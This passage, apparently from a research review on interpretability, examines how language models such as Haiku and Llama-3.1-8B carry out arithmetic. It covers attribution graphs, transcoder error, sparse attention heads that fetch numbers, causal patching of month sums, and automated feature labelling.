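Attribution graphs take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why. In a multiple-choice question from Ameisen and colleagues about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the "B" in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In the journal example, the graph doesn't show what leads the model to add the volume number to a founding year, which Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work. The cookie stories raise the same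 problem, because the sparse subgraph for bare sums fails on them before the late neurons can add anything.

The transcoder also misses part of what the MLPs do. Its normalized reconstruction error for Haiku is 21.7 percent, and the error terms that correct for this have no interpretation. The corrected copy matches the original model's output but may still use a different mechanism. When the researchers perturbed both in the same way, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

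Another graph covers a calculation with two steps, in which Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for 4 + 5 promote 9 as the output, but features that respond to the type of expression also route the 9 into the multiplication. Ordinary word problems need this kind of reuse whenever a sum is an intermediate result, though a single line of code is very different from a story.

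### Arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to attention, which attribution graphs hold fixed. It trains a replacement for each attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Each layer's replacement has about 32,000 simple heads instead of 32. Each simple head writes in a single direction, and only 128 are active on any token.

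On "36+62=", three simple heads fetch each number:

| Number | First head | Second head | Third head | Only number that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27 to 43 | Ends in 4, 5 or 6 | Ends in 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| Second | 38 to 63 | 55 to 99 | Ends in 2 | 62 |

The heads for the first number are in layer 16 and those for the second are in layer 15. In the closely related Llama-3-8B, the ordinary heads that carry the two numbers are in the same two layers.

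What a head responds to depends on the operation. One head responds in additions when the second number ends in 2, in subtractions when the smaller number ends in 2, and in divisions only when the second number is 2 itself. A study of additions alone would have described the head incompletely.

He and colleagues looked beyond the template by searching 100 million activations on held-out text for the places where each head is most active. They list an example for several of the arithmetic heads. Some examples involve a calculation, such as a 2.8 percent drop from 24,472 to 23,788, or a volume calculated as 1 × 30 / 3 = 10. But for a head that responds to a second number ending in 4, the example is a football team's 4-4-2 formation, which looks like a subtraction but requires no arithmetic. Each example is a single top activation, and the researchers did not intervene on the heads in these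 texts, so the examples show that the heads are active in ordinary text, not that the model uses them to calculate there.

### Later work

Feucht and colleagues have the most thorough causal evidence for sums that a text doesn't state, although their questions about months, weekdays and hours are templated. When Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong month for a question such as "twenty months after October", they copied the relevant part of its state into a plain sum. In 63 percent of cases, the model then output the correct total, which is 30 in this example. It had often added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Probes trained only on plain sums could also steer the answers to these questions. For example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 changed the answer from July to June. This took a tenfold increase in steering strength, which suggests that the probes capture only part of what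 later layers use.

Attribution graphs also exist for human-written problems. Zhao and colleagues computed them for solutions to GSM8K problems, with up to 4,096 features per graph, mainly to train their error classifier. By default, they traced each graph from the last token of a finished step, after the model had written the result.

Following addition features through thousands of natural problems would require automatic labels, which are still poor for arithmetic. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) used a language model to group and name the features in graphs for about 200 additions of two- and three-digit numbers. Only 12 of the 1,885 groups got a name that describes an arithmetic mechanism, while 65 percent were named after surface tokens. The groups still scored well on standard interpretability tests, so those tests wouldn't detect this failure to label the addition mechanisms.
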